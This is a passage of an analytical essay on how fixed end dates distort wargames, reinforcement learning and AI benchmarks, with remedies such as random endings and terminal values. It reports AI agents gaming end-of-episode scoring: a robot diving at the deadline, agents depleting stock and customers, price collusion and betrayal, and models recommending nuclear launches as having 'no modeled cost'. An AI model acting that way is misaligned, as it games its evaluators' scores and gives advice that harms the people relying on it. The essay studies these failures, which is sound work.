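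Playing each plan more often doesn't help either. Suppose chance events in the game add an error to each score, with a standard deviation of 6 points. The highest-scoring of ten plans is then worth −2.5 on average instead of −3.1, because the errors make planners a little less likely to pick the plans that score best and do the most harm afterwards. Repeating the games until the errors average out brings the average back to −3.1.

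Search does harm in this model only if r is below −8/20, or −0.4. At −0.3, the best of ten plans is worth about 3 points more than a random one. The threshold depends on how much of the war the game covers. If a very short game reduced the standard deviation of S to 2 points and left that of W at 20, search would do harm at any correlation below −0.1.

Nobody appears to have measured r for real war plans, so −0.5 is only an illustration. There are reasons to expect a negative value when plans gain points by using up things that aren't scored, such as missiles, an ally's trust or troops who could have guarded a captured city. But a plan can also improve both the score and the position afterwards, as sinking the landing fleet early did for Blue in the Taiwan games.

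### When stopping early does no harm

In the two-plan example, A would still be the right choice if the war ended within six turns of the game's end. The same would be true if all the candidate plans left Blue about equally well placed, for instance if they differed only in which port Blue used first.

A bad position also matters less if Blue can get out of it. Suppose that after turn 10 Blue could fall back from the long front to the short one by giving up 15 points once. Plan A would then be worth 85 points, lose points at the same rate as Plan B, and stay 15 points ahead for as long as the war lasted. The ranking of the two plans reverses in the original example because Blue is committed to the long front. In a short game, the plans to worry about are those that create commitments, such as an occupation or a broken treaty.

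The sponsor may also have asked a question that the horizon covers, as the Army did in its 2012 game.

### How a learning program picks up the habit

Programs that learn by trial and error can develop the same preference for short-term gains without anyone recommending a plan to them. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and gradually favors those that led to more reward. Developers usually train it in short runs called episodes and reset the simulation when time is up.

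Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two reasons for a time limit. Sometimes the task itself ends at the limit, and the program should be given the time remaining. In other cases the task has no end, and developers reset it only to train the program on a wider variety of situations. Treating this second kind of limit as a real ending, which they call a common mistake, trains the program to ignore what would happen afterwards.

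The smallest example has two positions. The program can stay in the first for no reward or jump to the second for 1 point, but the second is a trap that costs 1 point on every later step. A program that knows how many steps remain learns to wait until the final step and then jump. One that doesn't know does best by never jumping, which is also the right policy if the task has no end.

Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward. Given a clock and 300 steps, it learned to hop along and then throw itself forward just before time ran out to gain distance. Pardo and colleagues call this a "photo finish" and point out that the robot would have fallen if the simulation had continued. Without a clock it didn't learn the dive, but training was much less stable, and in one setting it learned to stand still and collect the bonus for staying upright.

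The robot dives because of how these programs estimate value. Suppose it earns 1 point a step for as long as it stays up, and each later step counts 1 percent less than the one before. Staying up indefinitely is then worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 points. If the program treats the time limit as a real ending, staying up on the last step is worth only 1 point, so a dive that earns 5 looks better.

Pardo and colleagues correct this by changing one term. When an episode ends because the robot fell, the program counts only the last reward. When it ends because time ran out, the program also adds its estimate of the final position's value. The last step of staying up then counts as 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100 points, more than the dive earns. They call the method partial-episode bootstrapping. In wargaming terms, it distinguishes truncation from termination and gives truncated runs a terminal value.

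In tests of the method, Hopper trained on episodes of only 200 steps but learned to keep going for at least a million, or about two hours of simulated time. In a task that involved pushing a cube to a series of targets, the program trained on 50-step episodes and then reached far more targets over 1,000 steps than the standard version did.

In a small grid with one goal worth 50 points and another worth 20, the corrected program always headed for the 50-point goal. A program that took its three-step limit into account went to whichever goal it could reach in time and otherwise stayed where it was. Each program learned the best policy for its own horizon.

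Pardo and colleagues acknowledge that the correction depends on a good estimate of the final position's value. In Hopper, the program can make one because a robot in mid-hop at step 200 looks much like one in mid-hop at step 50, and the program has data on what follows step 50. A wargame that always stops when the capital falls never produces a position with the capital taken and turns still to play, so a program trained on it would have nothing to base an estimate on.

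These experiments show that a program trained on runs that are cut short can learn moves that fail as soon as a run continues past the cutoff. They used small control programs rather than language models, so we can only infer that a language model trained on time-limited tasks would behave the same way.

### Nine advisers and a last move

A language model can also get its planning horizon from the user's instructions. Touchent had nine models advise a nuclear-armed state on the last of ten moves, and told them that a summit would "freeze the situation permanently" after that round. The leaders they advised expected to finish with more of a disputed resource than the opponent.

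The summit ends the game within the story, but it can freeze only the shares of the resource. The prompt left open what the world would be like for a country that had just destroyed its neighbor, and most of the models treated that as worth nothing. GPT-5.2 launched while far ahead and explained, in a reply in Japanese, that doing so had "no modeled cost."

In that winning position, a launch did not improve the score. Each side chose a level of pressure and gained only if its level was higher than the other's. The opponent could go no higher than 8, so Alpha, the side the models advised, could guarantee its lead of 55 percent to 10 by choosing 8. GPT-5.2 nevertheless cited "residual uncertainty" in its English reply. Claude Sonnet 4.6 observed in one reply that Alpha had already won on points. It launched anyway because it took the mission to be maximizing control, although the instructions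 asked only for more control than the opponent had.

The models could take the effects of a nuclear strike into account. Of Sonnet's 30 English replies from the winning position, 13 mentioned something like morality or civilian deaths. Only one of those 13 recommended a launch, compared with 11 of the other 17. With an English prompt, Sonnet launched 37 percent of the time when Touchent told it to reason in Japanese, and 93 percent when told to reason in English. Few replies discussed what would happen after the summit. In one that did, Sonnet was losing and reasoning in Japanese, and it discussed what position the country would be in afterwards and accepted defeat.

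The replies show that a model may leave later consequences out of its advice even when it knows about them, and that a change of wording can lead it to include them. Touchent can't say whether the moral language caused the restraint, since a model produces its reasons and its decision together.

The game setting probably matters too. Several models refused to answer when Touchent asked them directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine answered when the question was presented as a move in an academic game.

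### Business agents scored on a fixed date

Since 2025, researchers have published tests in which a language model runs a simulated business until a set date. The tests provide no evidence about war, but the simulator records every order and payment, so researchers can see in detail what an agent does as the end approaches. The tests differ in how they value the final position.

| Test | Length | What counts at the end | Value of unsold stock |
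| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Backlund and Petersson, one vending machine | 2,000 messages | Cash and stock | Wholesale price |
| Epoch AI, the second version of that test | One year | Cash | Nothing |
| Chen and colleagues, a software company | 500 days | Cash | No stock, and customers count for nothing |
| Yan and colleagues, eight competing firms | 500 days | Cash and stock, less starting value | About 31% of cost |
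| Shi and colleagues, 20 vending machines | 180 days | Cash and stock that has not expired | Full cost |

The clearest end-of-game behavior comes from *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026). Their score leaves out a firm's brand, production capacity, accumulated knowledge and unfinished projects, which they write gives agents an incentive to avoid late investment. The largest research project costs $75,000 and takes a median of 150 days, so one started after day 350 will probably finish too late to count. Stock also loses value. A mid-range product costs $48 and initially sells for $75, but a unit left unsold on day 500 counts for $15.

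In one run, GPT-6 Astra set all its reorder targets to zero on day 490. It bought nothing over the last ten days, took in $39,775, and finished with 53 units, having started the simulation with 1,200. If the firm had to open on day 501, it would have almost nothing to sell for the five to ten days that deliveries take. At the initial profit margin of about 36 percent, that gap would cost roughly $7,000 to $14,000, compared with a final score of about $68,000.

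Astra played correctly given how the game was scored. Across the main runs, the two best agents, Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, also finished with the least stock, worth under $1,400 on average. Yan and colleagues found that the ranking stayed the same when they removed the value of stock from the score, but this only rescored decisions the agents had already made. They note that testing a different horizon would require new runs.

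*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) gave each agent $1 million to run a software company and graded it only on cash at day 500. GPT-5.6 Sol may have run down its business to raise cash. Its best run ended with $11.3 million and no customers, having let the last of them go by day 420. Claude Fable 5's best run ended with $12.6 million and a working customer base, but the score gave it no credit for those customers.

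A buyer might not have paid much for that business, since Fable's balance rose by only about $43,000 over the last month. The fixed date can't fully explain the departures, because Claude Opus 4.8 ran out of customers around the middle of the simulation, when it still had time to win more. Chen and colleagues also tried a 50-day version, in which no model finished above its starting balance. Agents that fitted their strategy well to a short horizon would have spent little and finished close to $1 million, so the models may not adapt to the length of a game as well as the theory suggests.

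A score that includes the value of what is left at the end can err in the opposite way. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) counts unsold goods at the price the agent paid. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the run with the highest net worth, in which it kept ordering new products instead of using those in storage. Only one of the ten runs by the two best models ended with more money in hand than the $500 it began with, and it was not the run with the highest net worth. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the newer version counts only the money balance, a measure that would have ranked those runs differently.

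*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) also counts stock at cost, but writes off anything that has expired. In one run, Kimi K3 ordered the same bundle of 21 products six times between days 136 and 169, including some that hadn't sold at all in that period. It already had 2,158 units of one of these in the warehouse when it ordered 80 more. Until those units expired, they lowered the score only by about 65 yuan a day in rent. Losses after day 180 would not have counted, though Kimi K3 still had the lowest average score of the five models.

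Other tests use the same kind of ending. The agent in *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) must finish the 2026 calendar year with as much money as possible. In a year-long contest reported in Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon undercut it. This happened too early for the approaching end to be the likely reason. Agents also exploit scoring flaws unrelated to time. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) set a revenue target for simulated coffee firms, and some pairs of rivals met it by selling goods back and forth at inflated prices.

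A developer who uses such a score to choose between models is comparing candidates, much as a staff compares plans. If the models that are best at selling off a business score highest, the developer will tend to pick them. Nobody has tested whether a model chosen this way gives more short-sighted advice in other work.

### Military planning with language models

By 2025 the US military was paying for systems that could automate the comparison of plans. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists eight programs from 2024 and 2025 that use or probably use language models to support decisions. Scale AI, Microsoft and the weapons maker Anduril won the contract for one of them, Thunderforge, in March 2025. Its purposes include drafting operations plans and the "automated wargaming of courses of action," initially for the commands that cover Europe and the Indo-Pacific.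 For another program, Defense Llama, Scale AI adapted Meta's Llama 3 to tasks such as generating courses of action.

Drinkall's list gives each program's purpose, but not how far ahead it plays a plan or how it scores one. One reason to want these details is that in the model above, searching 1,000 plans instead of 10 doubled the loss. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) recommends language models for wargaming partly because they let planners run many more simulations than people could alone.

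Published tests of language models in this role state their time horizons, which are short, and none scores the position that results from following the advice. Elbaum and Panter ran a 14-day game between eight countries, all played by one small model, and scored only how far each country escalated. A prompt asking the model to think about de-escalation cut the average escalation score by 57 percent, and they conclude that calls to restrict such models are premature.

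But the same prompt cut the score on the final day by only 42 percent, to 6.5, which was still more than twice that version's average for the whole game. The prompt may therefore have partly delayed escalation, but a game that stops on day 14 can't show whether it did. Elbaum and Panter acknowledge that the fixed period is a limitation and that their game doesn't measure whether a country achieves its aims.

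Drinkall's own experiment suggests that the length of play affects such scores. Three models chose targets in 90 simulated crises, and the average expected civilian harm per strike rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. All three models would have looked safer if play had stopped after the early turns.

Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, gave six models the same crisis exercises as graduate students, with at most two rounds each, and measured how often the models and students made the same choices. Agreement ranged from 25 to 54 percent in the first round and from 16 to 33 percent in the second. A model that matched the students perfectly would also neglect whatever they neglected, and students who know that round 2 is the last have little reason to think about what would happen after it.

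There appears to be no published case of a military planning system recommending the wrong plan because its game ended too soon. The arithmetic holds if high-scoring plans tend to leave bad positions when the game ends, and in the business tests, agents depleted what the score did not count. Whether either finding applies to Thunderforge depends on scoring rules that its developers have not made public.

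### Why the mistake is hard to see

The lack of known cases is weak reassurance, because a commander carries out one plan and never learns how the others would have turned out. If Blue adopts plan A, the war goes as the game predicted for ten turns, and Blue has 100 points. Everyone involved then has good reason to trust the game more. By turn 20 Blue is down to 40 points, but nobody can observe that plan B would have left it with 60.

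The decline may not look like a planning error. Suppose the planners assumed that A, like B, would lose 1 point a turn after the game stopped, and that chance adds a standard deviation of 10 points each turn. Over ten turns they expect to lose 10 points and actually lose 60. Chance alone gives a standard deviation of about 32 points over that time, so a shortfall of 50 or more would happen about 6 percent of the time even if the assumption were right. That is low enough to raise suspicion, but a staff with one war to learn from could easily blame bad luck or a change in the enemy's tactics.

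The people who chose the plan may also have left their posts by then, as General Franks had in Iraq, so the trouble can look like their successors' fault.

The more plans a staff compares, the more outcomes it never learns, because it carries out only one plan. If it compares a thousand, it never finds out how the other 999 would have turned out. In a simulation, unlike a war, someone could go back and play a rejected plan for another ten turns if the staff had saved the position that plan had reached at turn 10.

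## Ways to end and score a game so the future counts

If the staff saved the position at turn 10, they can play on from it to see what follows. They can also hide the end date from the players or set it at random, include the value of the final position in the score, or rank the plans at several end dates. These remedies differ in how much effort they take and in which effects of a fixed ending they address.

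### Leaving the end to chance

Take the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and suppose that after every round the game continues with probability p. Against a partner who plays grim trigger, cooperating earns 3 points a round for an average of 1/(1 − p) rounds. Defecting at once earns 5 points now and 1 in each later round, of which there are p/(1 − p) on average. Cooperating is at least as good when

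3/(1 − p) ≥ 5 + p/(1 − p).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − p gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4p, so p must be at least 0.5. The condition is the same in every round because the chance of another round never changes. Unraveling cannot start, since the players never reach a round that they know is the last. With other payoffs, the threshold is (T − R)/(T − P), where T is the payoff for defecting on a cooperator, R is the payoff for joint cooperation, and P is the payoff for joint defection. Here that is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

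Dal Bó (2004), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, tested this on 390 students in Los Angeles, in the experiment that Zheng and colleagues later repeated with language models. After each round, one student rolled a four-sided die in front of the others to decide whether the game went on. Cooperation was about four times as high when the chance of another round was 3/4 as in one-round games. Comparing games of the same average length round by round shows what a fixed end did:

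| Round | Random end, average of 4 rounds | Fixed end after 4 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 46% | 35% |
| 2 | 41% | 22% |
| 3 | 39% | 19% |
| 4 | 35% | 11% |

The students also cooperated more when the chance of another round was above the level needed to sustain cooperation. Dal Bó used two sets of payoffs, one that needs a continuation probability of about 54 percent to sustain cooperation and one that needs about 45 percent. When the actual probability was 50 percent, both players cooperated in 3 percent of rounds with the first set and 19 percent with the second. A designer who wants agreements to be possible in a game therefore has to consider both the payoffs and the chance that play will continue.

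### A random end in a wargame

A game with a 0.5 probability of continuing after each round lasts only two rounds on average. For a four-day wargame to last eight turns on average, the probability of continuing after each turn must be 7/8. The game would then end within two turns 23 percent of the time, and 12 percent of the time it would still be running after turn 16, by which time the players would have left.

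Hobby designers usually compromise by playing a set number of turns and then rolling dice. *Game Design #111* describes a version in which the game continues after turn 5 on a roll of 3 or more, after turn 6 on 4 or more, and after turn 7 on 5 or more. The chance of ending rises from one third to one half to two thirds. In the bridge example with losses counted, the attack is worth 7.2q − 3.2 points, where q is the chance that Red gets no reply. It is therefore worth −0.8 points on turn 5, 0.4 on turn 6 and 1.6 on turn 7, so attacking is again worthwhile from turn 6. With a constant one-sixth chance of ending, the attack would be worth −2 points on every turn. The schedule also has a latest possible end, which players can work back from.

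The essay's designer objects instead that dice ignore what the two sides want. One side may need more time, while the other may want to stop when it holds the objectives. In the designer's own air combat rules, each side's aircraft share a pool of fuel and munitions, and a side that has used up its pool can fight on only with a severe handicap. Players can make the battle last longer by firing less. This kind of ending comes close to termination because it results from what happens in the battle.

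When a game may end at random after any turn, the losing side is in the position of the ruler who fears a coup. If its chances of winning are the same as the ruler's, it should gamble at once when the game has more than about a 16 percent chance of ending after each turn, and play steadily when the chance is lower, such as one in eight. A constant chance of ending removes the last-minute gamble, but if the designer sets it too high, the losing side will have reason to gamble at the start instead.

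### What players do when the end is uncertain

The benefits of an uncertain end look smaller outside Dal Bó's experiment. In *The Impact of the Termination Rule in Cooperation Experiments*, Normann and Wallace (2004) had 40 pairs of students play a prisoner's dilemma for at least 22 rounds. They told some pairs that the game would stop at round 22 and others only that it would last at least that long. For the rest, each further round had either a one-sixth or a five-sixths chance of being played.

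| What the players knew | Cooperation in the first 22 rounds |
| --- | --- |
| Game ends after round 22 | 42% |
| Game lasts at least 22 rounds | 51% |
| After round 22, a 1/6 chance of each further round | 60% |
| After round 22, a 5/6 chance of each further round | 61% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. But each row covers only ten pairs, and with a known end one pair cooperated in all 44 of its choices and another in only one, so the experiment could detect only a very large effect. The continuation probability made no difference either, although in theory a one-in-six chance of continuing is too low to sustain cooperation. Cooperation dropped significantly near the end only when the players knew which round was last, and the drop was confined to the last three rounds.

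Normann and Wallace conclude that experimenters may as well announce when a game will end, since most of them test for a drop in cooperation in the last rounds and discard those rounds if they find one. Wargame analysts could do the same by scheduling two more turns than they intend to study. This would keep late grabs and betrayals out of the findings, but the extra turns would take up about a day of a four-day game. The study would also still stop at a chosen turn, so analysts would not learn what the position at that turn was worth.

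Uncertainty about when a game will end can also make players nervous. Bruttel, Felgendreher and colleagues (2019), in *Strategic ignorance in repeated prisoners’ dilemma experiments*, let 384 people decide whether to learn the length of a game that would last between 7 and 17 rounds. About 22 percent chose not to know. Between the second-to-last round and the last, cooperation fell from 38 to 14 percent when both players knew the length, and from 33 to 30 percent when neither did. Uninformed pairs also cooperated more in the first round but seemed to cooperate less in the middle, perhaps because any round after the seventh might be the last. The difference in the middle rounds was not significant, and uninformed pairs earned no more overall. Few pairs were uninformed, and people who prefer not to know may be more trusting to begin with.

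When only one of the two players knew how long the game would last, that player was more likely to defect in the last round. Wargames can easily create the same imbalance, because the people playing Red often work for the organizers and have seen the schedule.

Giving players private, conflicting information about a game's length can work better than giving them none. *Time to Defect* (Bruttel, Güth and Kamecke, 2007) uses a design in which each player gets a signal about the length. The higher signal is the true length, and the lower one is too short by a fixed number of rounds, say five. A player whose signal is 10 knows that the game lasts either 10 or 15 rounds.

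Suppose it is round 10, a player's signal is 10, the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and both players have cooperated so far. If the game is ending, the partner had a signal of 5, has known the true length since round 6, and defects now. If five rounds remain, the partner has a signal of 15 and will cooperate to the end. Cooperating now earns 0 points in the first case and 3 × 5 + 5 = 20 in the second, if the player defects in round 15. Defecting now earns 1 point in the first case and 5 + 5 × 1 = 10 in the second. Cooperating earns an average of 10 points and defecting 5.5, so the player should cooperate even though round 10 may be the last. In the experiments, many players did cooperate past the round given by their own signal.

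### Betting on the last round

Players who face a random end may try to guess it. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) had 100 students and 149 online workers play 24 games against a computer, after telling them that it played grim trigger and what that meant. The players knew the chance of another round, which ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 across games. The threshold was again 0.5, so the best plan was to cooperate throughout a game when the chance was higher and defect throughout when it was lower. Nobody had reason to cooperate at first and defect later, because the chance stayed the same within each game and the computer would never defect first.

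Yet 78 percent of the students and 69 percent of the online workers did so at least once. Duffy and colleagues call this end-timing. These players apparently thought that a game that had lasted several rounds was due to stop, as gamblers expect black after a roulette wheel has come up red five times. Some of the switches were probably careless, since many players also made plain mistakes. But plain mistakes became rarer with practice, while end-timing rose from 10 percent of the students' games in the first half of the session to 14 percent in the second.

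With human partners, a late defection may come from fear of being betrayed first. The students played against a computer, so that fear can't explain their defections, and these results suggest that some players still make last-turn grabs when the end is random. Wargame players have better clues than the students did about when the game will end, such as the lunch break, the closing briefing and their flights home.

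The lengths drawn for early games can also affect how people play later ones. Mengel, Orlandi and Weidenholzer (2021), in *Match length realization and cooperation in indefinitely repeated games*, reanalyzed 103 laboratory sessions in which games ended at random. Where most of the early games happened to run long, players cooperated about 46 percent of the time in the later ones, compared with 32 percent otherwise. If one plan happens to get longer games than another, the effect of game length can look like a difference between the plans. Control can prevent this by drawing the end dates in advance and using the same ones for every plan.

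This kind of luck may also explain a contrary result. In *Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time*, Bigoni, Casari and colleagues (2015) let 240 people change their choice six or seven times a second. In games of about 20 seconds, cooperation was 63 percent with a known end and 52 percent with a random one. In games of about a minute, it was about 66 percent with either. Bigoni and colleagues think people learn more slowly which strategies work when games vary unpredictably in length. Mengel and colleagues found that the experiment's results depended on which lengths had been drawn. Wargames with turns of several days are closer to Dal Bó's games, but the contrary result matters for computer simulations in which both sides can react immediately.

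Even a perfectly unpredictable end affects only the players' behavior. It does not add phases that a campaign game leaves out, and it does not change the comparison of plans A and B unless some games last until turn 16 or later, because A leads at every earlier turn.

### Giving the final position a value

The designer can instead let the game stop on the announced turn and add a terminal value to the score. In the bridge example, Blue would keep the bridge only one time in five if Red had another turn. The rules can therefore pay 0.2 × 10 = 2 points for holding it at the end instead of 10, and deduct 0.8 × 5 = 4 for the danger to the force. The last-turn attack is then worth

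0.6 × (2 − 4) − 0.4 × 5 = −3.2 points,

exactly what it was worth one turn earlier.

The estimate only has to be accurate enough to show whether the attack is worthwhile. If the estimated chance of a successful counterattack is c, the attack is worth 4 − 9c points, which is negative whenever c is above 44 percent. An umpire who estimates 60 percent when the true chance is 80 percent still correctly discourages Blue from attacking.

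Rules can give points for an alliance that is still intact when play stops and deduct more points for a disaster than for an ordinary defeat.

Engineers have long used terminal values to control machines and chemical plants. In a method called model predictive control, a computer plans perhaps 20 steps ahead, carries out the first step, and then plans again from the plant's new state. If it scored only those 20 steps, it could choose a plan that does well over them but leaves the plant unstable. Engineers therefore add to each plan's score an estimate of how well the plant will run afterwards, or require every plan to end in a state from which a simple backup controller can keep the plant safe.

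A requirement like this may suit wargames better than a point value. Control could rule that a plan succeeds only if Blue could supply all its units for five more turns without reinforcements. Umpires can check this from the map and the stock tables, but they would struggle to say how many points a thin supply line is worth. The test would have been useful for the coalition that reached the refugee camps in the Army's 2012 game.

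Factory planners have the same problem with stock, since a twelve-week plan that gives no value to leftover goods will run the warehouse down by the end, as GPT-6 Astra did with its simulated firm. Planners can require a minimum closing stock or credit each unit left over. Many also draw up a new twelve-week plan every week, so they never carry out the last weeks of any plan. A military staff can play ten turns, commit only to the first three, and then play ten more from the resulting position. This helps with decisions that can wait, but not with plan A if the advance to the long front happens on turn 2.

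### How a terminal value goes wrong

Players will exploit a badly set terminal value. Suppose a business game lets firms buy a product for $48 and credits them with $60 for each unit left at the end. On the last day, every firm should spend all its cash on stock it can't sell, gaining $12 a unit. The credit for anything players can still buy should therefore be no higher than its price.

Scoring unused weapons can create the same problem. Suppose a missile left in storage is worth 2 points, a landing ship is worth 10, and a missile has a 15 percent chance of sinking one. Firing the missile gains 1.5 points on average, less than the 2 points for keeping it, so a player who wants the best score will save missiles while the invasion fleet unloads. The ship is valued too low, because its value should include what the troops aboard will do after they land.

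A wrong estimate can also reverse the ranking of plans. If the war lasts eight turns beyond turn 10, plan A finishes with 52 points and plan B with 62. But if the umpires think A will lose 4 points a turn because of its long front, instead of 6, they will credit A with 68 and recommend it. They would also have recommended A without any terminal value, but with less reason to trust the recommendation.

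Analysts can base the estimate on evidence by looking for early signs of later success. They collect past cases in which they know both the early situation and the eventual outcome, measure how the two are related, and use that relationship to predict the outcome of a new case. Medical researchers do this when a trial is too short to measure survival, so they record blood pressure or tumor size instead.

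The method assumes that the treatment affects the final outcome only through the early signs that the analysts measured, and that the relationship between those signs and the outcome in the old cases still holds in the new one. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with such heartbeats died more often. A large trial then found that patients on two of the drugs were more likely to die than those on a placebo. The drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats but also did harm in another way, so the first assumption failed.

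For a campaign game, the early signs might be the towns held and the troops lost by turn 10. Two plans that each hold eight towns after 500 casualties would get the same prediction, even if one had left 10,000 enemy fighters behind its lines. Counting bypassed fighters would fix that case, but only if the analysts think to include them. They also have few past wars to learn from, and can get more data only by playing some games past the usual stopping point.

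### Playing on

The simplest way to find out what a position is worth is to keep playing. Control can add a single epilogue turn set a year or more later, or hand the position to new players.

The US Naval War College did something close to this in its Global War Game, an annual game, first played in 1979, about war between the United States and the Soviet Union. The early games were short, according to the college's account, which lordroel (2016) reposted on a history forum. The 1980 game reached only the fifth day after the start of the war. The Soviet side stopped fighting after the United States threatened an all-out nuclear attack, but regarded this as a temporary pause. The 1981 game also covered about five days of fighting and ended with a nuclear ceasefire while a conventional war continued in Turkey.

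The college began its 1982 game with the war already under way. Players at the National Defense University had gone through the crisis and the first fighting in a separate game called Globex-82. According to the account, this let the 1982 game go further into the war than it otherwise could have. In 1979, the organizers had instead scripted the land war in Europe in advance so that players could get past the first few days.

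The college then extended the idea from one game to a series. According to Blackwell's synopsis of *Global War Game 2nd Series* (Gile, 2004), the second series picked up where the first had stopped, with a major war between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, to explore a long war in the 1990s. RAND ran a game on a similar subject in 1987. *Political-military game of protracted conventional war in Europe* reports that one of the issues was whether such a war would be hard to end if either side occupied part of West Germany. There would have been no reason to consider this in a game that stopped when the front settled.

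Continuing a game takes a lot of time and many people. Naval Submarine League's *In the Global War Games* describes a three-week summer event that drew at least 300 people. Events can also make a long series obsolete. In July 1989 the college started another five-year series, about a slow decline of Soviet power. Most of that decline took place within two or three months around Christmas, and the Naval Submarine League reports that the series ended early. From 1990 the college combined a set of possible future worlds with a large group of possible crises, which made its games less dependent on a single forecast.

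Globex-82 and the 1982 game spread one war across two institutions, so the same people did not have to play all of it. A handover like this can change behavior if the first team knows about it and shares in the final score, because Blue would then have to leave its successors a position they could hold. If its score stops at the handover, the first team has the same reasons as before to seize the bridge on its last turn.

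The new players' skill and luck also affect the score. Suppose teams that inherit plan A's position average 40 points by turn 20 and teams that inherit plan B's average 60, with a standard deviation of 12 points in each case. If one team plays each position, plan A scores higher about 12 percent of the time, even though it is the worse plan. With four teams for each position, plan A has the higher average only about 1 percent of the time, but the organizers need eight teams.

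A staff can save effort by playing on from only some of its plans, but it has to choose them carefully. In the model from the previous section, where high-scoring plans tend to leave bad positions, the plan with the highest early score out of 1,000 is worth −6.5 points over the whole war. Playing on from the ten highest scorers and picking the best overall gives a plan worth about 21 points, while doing the same with ten random plans gives one worth about 27, because shortlisting by early score discards some of the best plans. If the correlation between the early score and the position left were −0.3 instead of −0.5, the shortlist would do better than the random ten, so a staff that doesn't know the correlation might play on from some high scorers and some random plans.

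An epilogue also has a last turn. Red can now reply to the attack on the bridge, but nobody can reply to Red, and allies who used to betray each other in round 10 can do so in round 11. Setting the epilogue years later helps, because a position that lasts for years is less likely to depend on a single move. But Control then has to decide what happened in between, and the players react to Control's guesses as much as to their own earlier choices.

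### Ranking the plans at several horizons

Even if the staff doesn't know how long the war will last and has no good estimate of what a position is worth, it can report how its advice depends on the end date. Suppose plan A leads plan B by 30 points at turn 10 and by 15 at turn 13, the two are level at turn 16, and B leads by 20 at turn 20. The staff can then tell the commander that A is better if the war ends before turn 16 and B is better if it goes on longer. The commander, who may know more about the prospects for a ceasefire, can judge which is more likely.

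Planning only for the most likely end date can lead to the wrong choice. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that the war ends on turn 10, when plan A leads plan B by 30 points, and a 30 percent chance that it lasts until turn 30, when A has −20 points and B has 50. A's average lead is 0.7 × 30 − 0.3 × 70 = 0, so the plans are equally good even though the war will probably be short. If a long war is any more likely than that, B is better.

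Analysts can get the later scores in two ways, which can give different answers. They can take games that players believed would end on turn 10, continue them with the same orders, and record the score at later dates. Or they can run new games and tell the players that the end is on turn 20. In the new games, Blue might accept the one-time loss from falling back to the short front, and the advice would go back to A. Continuing the old games measures how bad the position is if nobody adapts. A staff should run new games before it rejects a plan.

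Scoring a game at several dates can also help a staff see that it is still undecided. Most American teams in the 2024 Taiwan game looked beaten after a week but were in a better position two weeks later. If the ranking changes between the last two dates, the staff has little reason to think it has settled. But a ranking that stays the same at turns 10, 13, 16 and 20 is weak evidence about turn 50, and each added turn depends more heavily on the umpires' assumptions.

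### Testing AI advisers

When a language model is the adviser, analysts can change what the prompt says about the ending without changing how long the simulation runs. They can present the same situation and say that the game ends on turn 10, ends on turn 20, ends at an unknown time, or passes to a successor on turn 11. If the recommended plan changes, the model is fitting its advice to the end date. That is appropriate if the war itself would end then, but not if only the exercise would.

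The test needs a control, because models also react to wording, as they did in the one-round games that Zheng and colleagues ran. Analysts should describe each ending in at least two equivalent ways. If the advice changes as much between two descriptions of an ending on turn 10 as between endings on turn 10 and turn 20, the end date may not explain the change.

A single answer from a model is not enough. If the model recommends plan A in about half of 20 trials, the margin of error on that share is about 22 percentage points either way, so only large differences between versions are informative. Extra trials cost little compared with another day of a human game.

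Leaving out the number of turns may not hide the end of the game from a model. The prompt may mention a ten-day campaign, or the model may assume a round number on its own, as Sonnet did in Chupilkin's standoff. Analysts can ask the model when it expects the exercise to end and compare its answer with its advice.

### Which effects each method removes

| Method | Last-turn grabs | Unraveling | Deadline gambles | Missing phases of the war |
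| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random or hidden end | Fewer, if the chance of ending on any turn is low | Prevented in theory above the threshold, and reduced in some experiments | No rush at the end, but an early gamble if the chance of ending is too high | No effect |
| Terminal value | Removed, if the value allows for the enemy's reply | Removed between partners who trust each other, if an intact alliance counts | Removed, if disaster counts as much worse than defeat | Included only as an estimate |
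| Playing on | Moved to the new last turn | Moved to a later round | Moved to the new deadline | Included as far as play continues |
| Several horizons | Exposed when a later score reverses the gain | Exposed by new games with a different end | Exposed if the score includes the later cost | Exposed only if play or scoring reaches them |

Hiding the end of the game affects only the players, so it suits games that study their behavior in alliances, truces and arms agreements. Comparing several time horizons changes what the sponsor hears without affecting the players, and it is the only one of the four methods that does not require anyone to decide beforehand when the war ends or what a position is worth.

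Organizers can also combine these methods. In a four-day game with eight turns, they could play six, save the position, and spend the last day on two turns set several months later, with Red's players free to exploit whatever Blue had left undefended. If Blue's team knew this from the start, it would have a reason to guard the ports it captured. Analysts could then compare the scores after turns 6, 7 and 8. The last two turns would take up a quarter of the playing time, leaving less for the opening battles.
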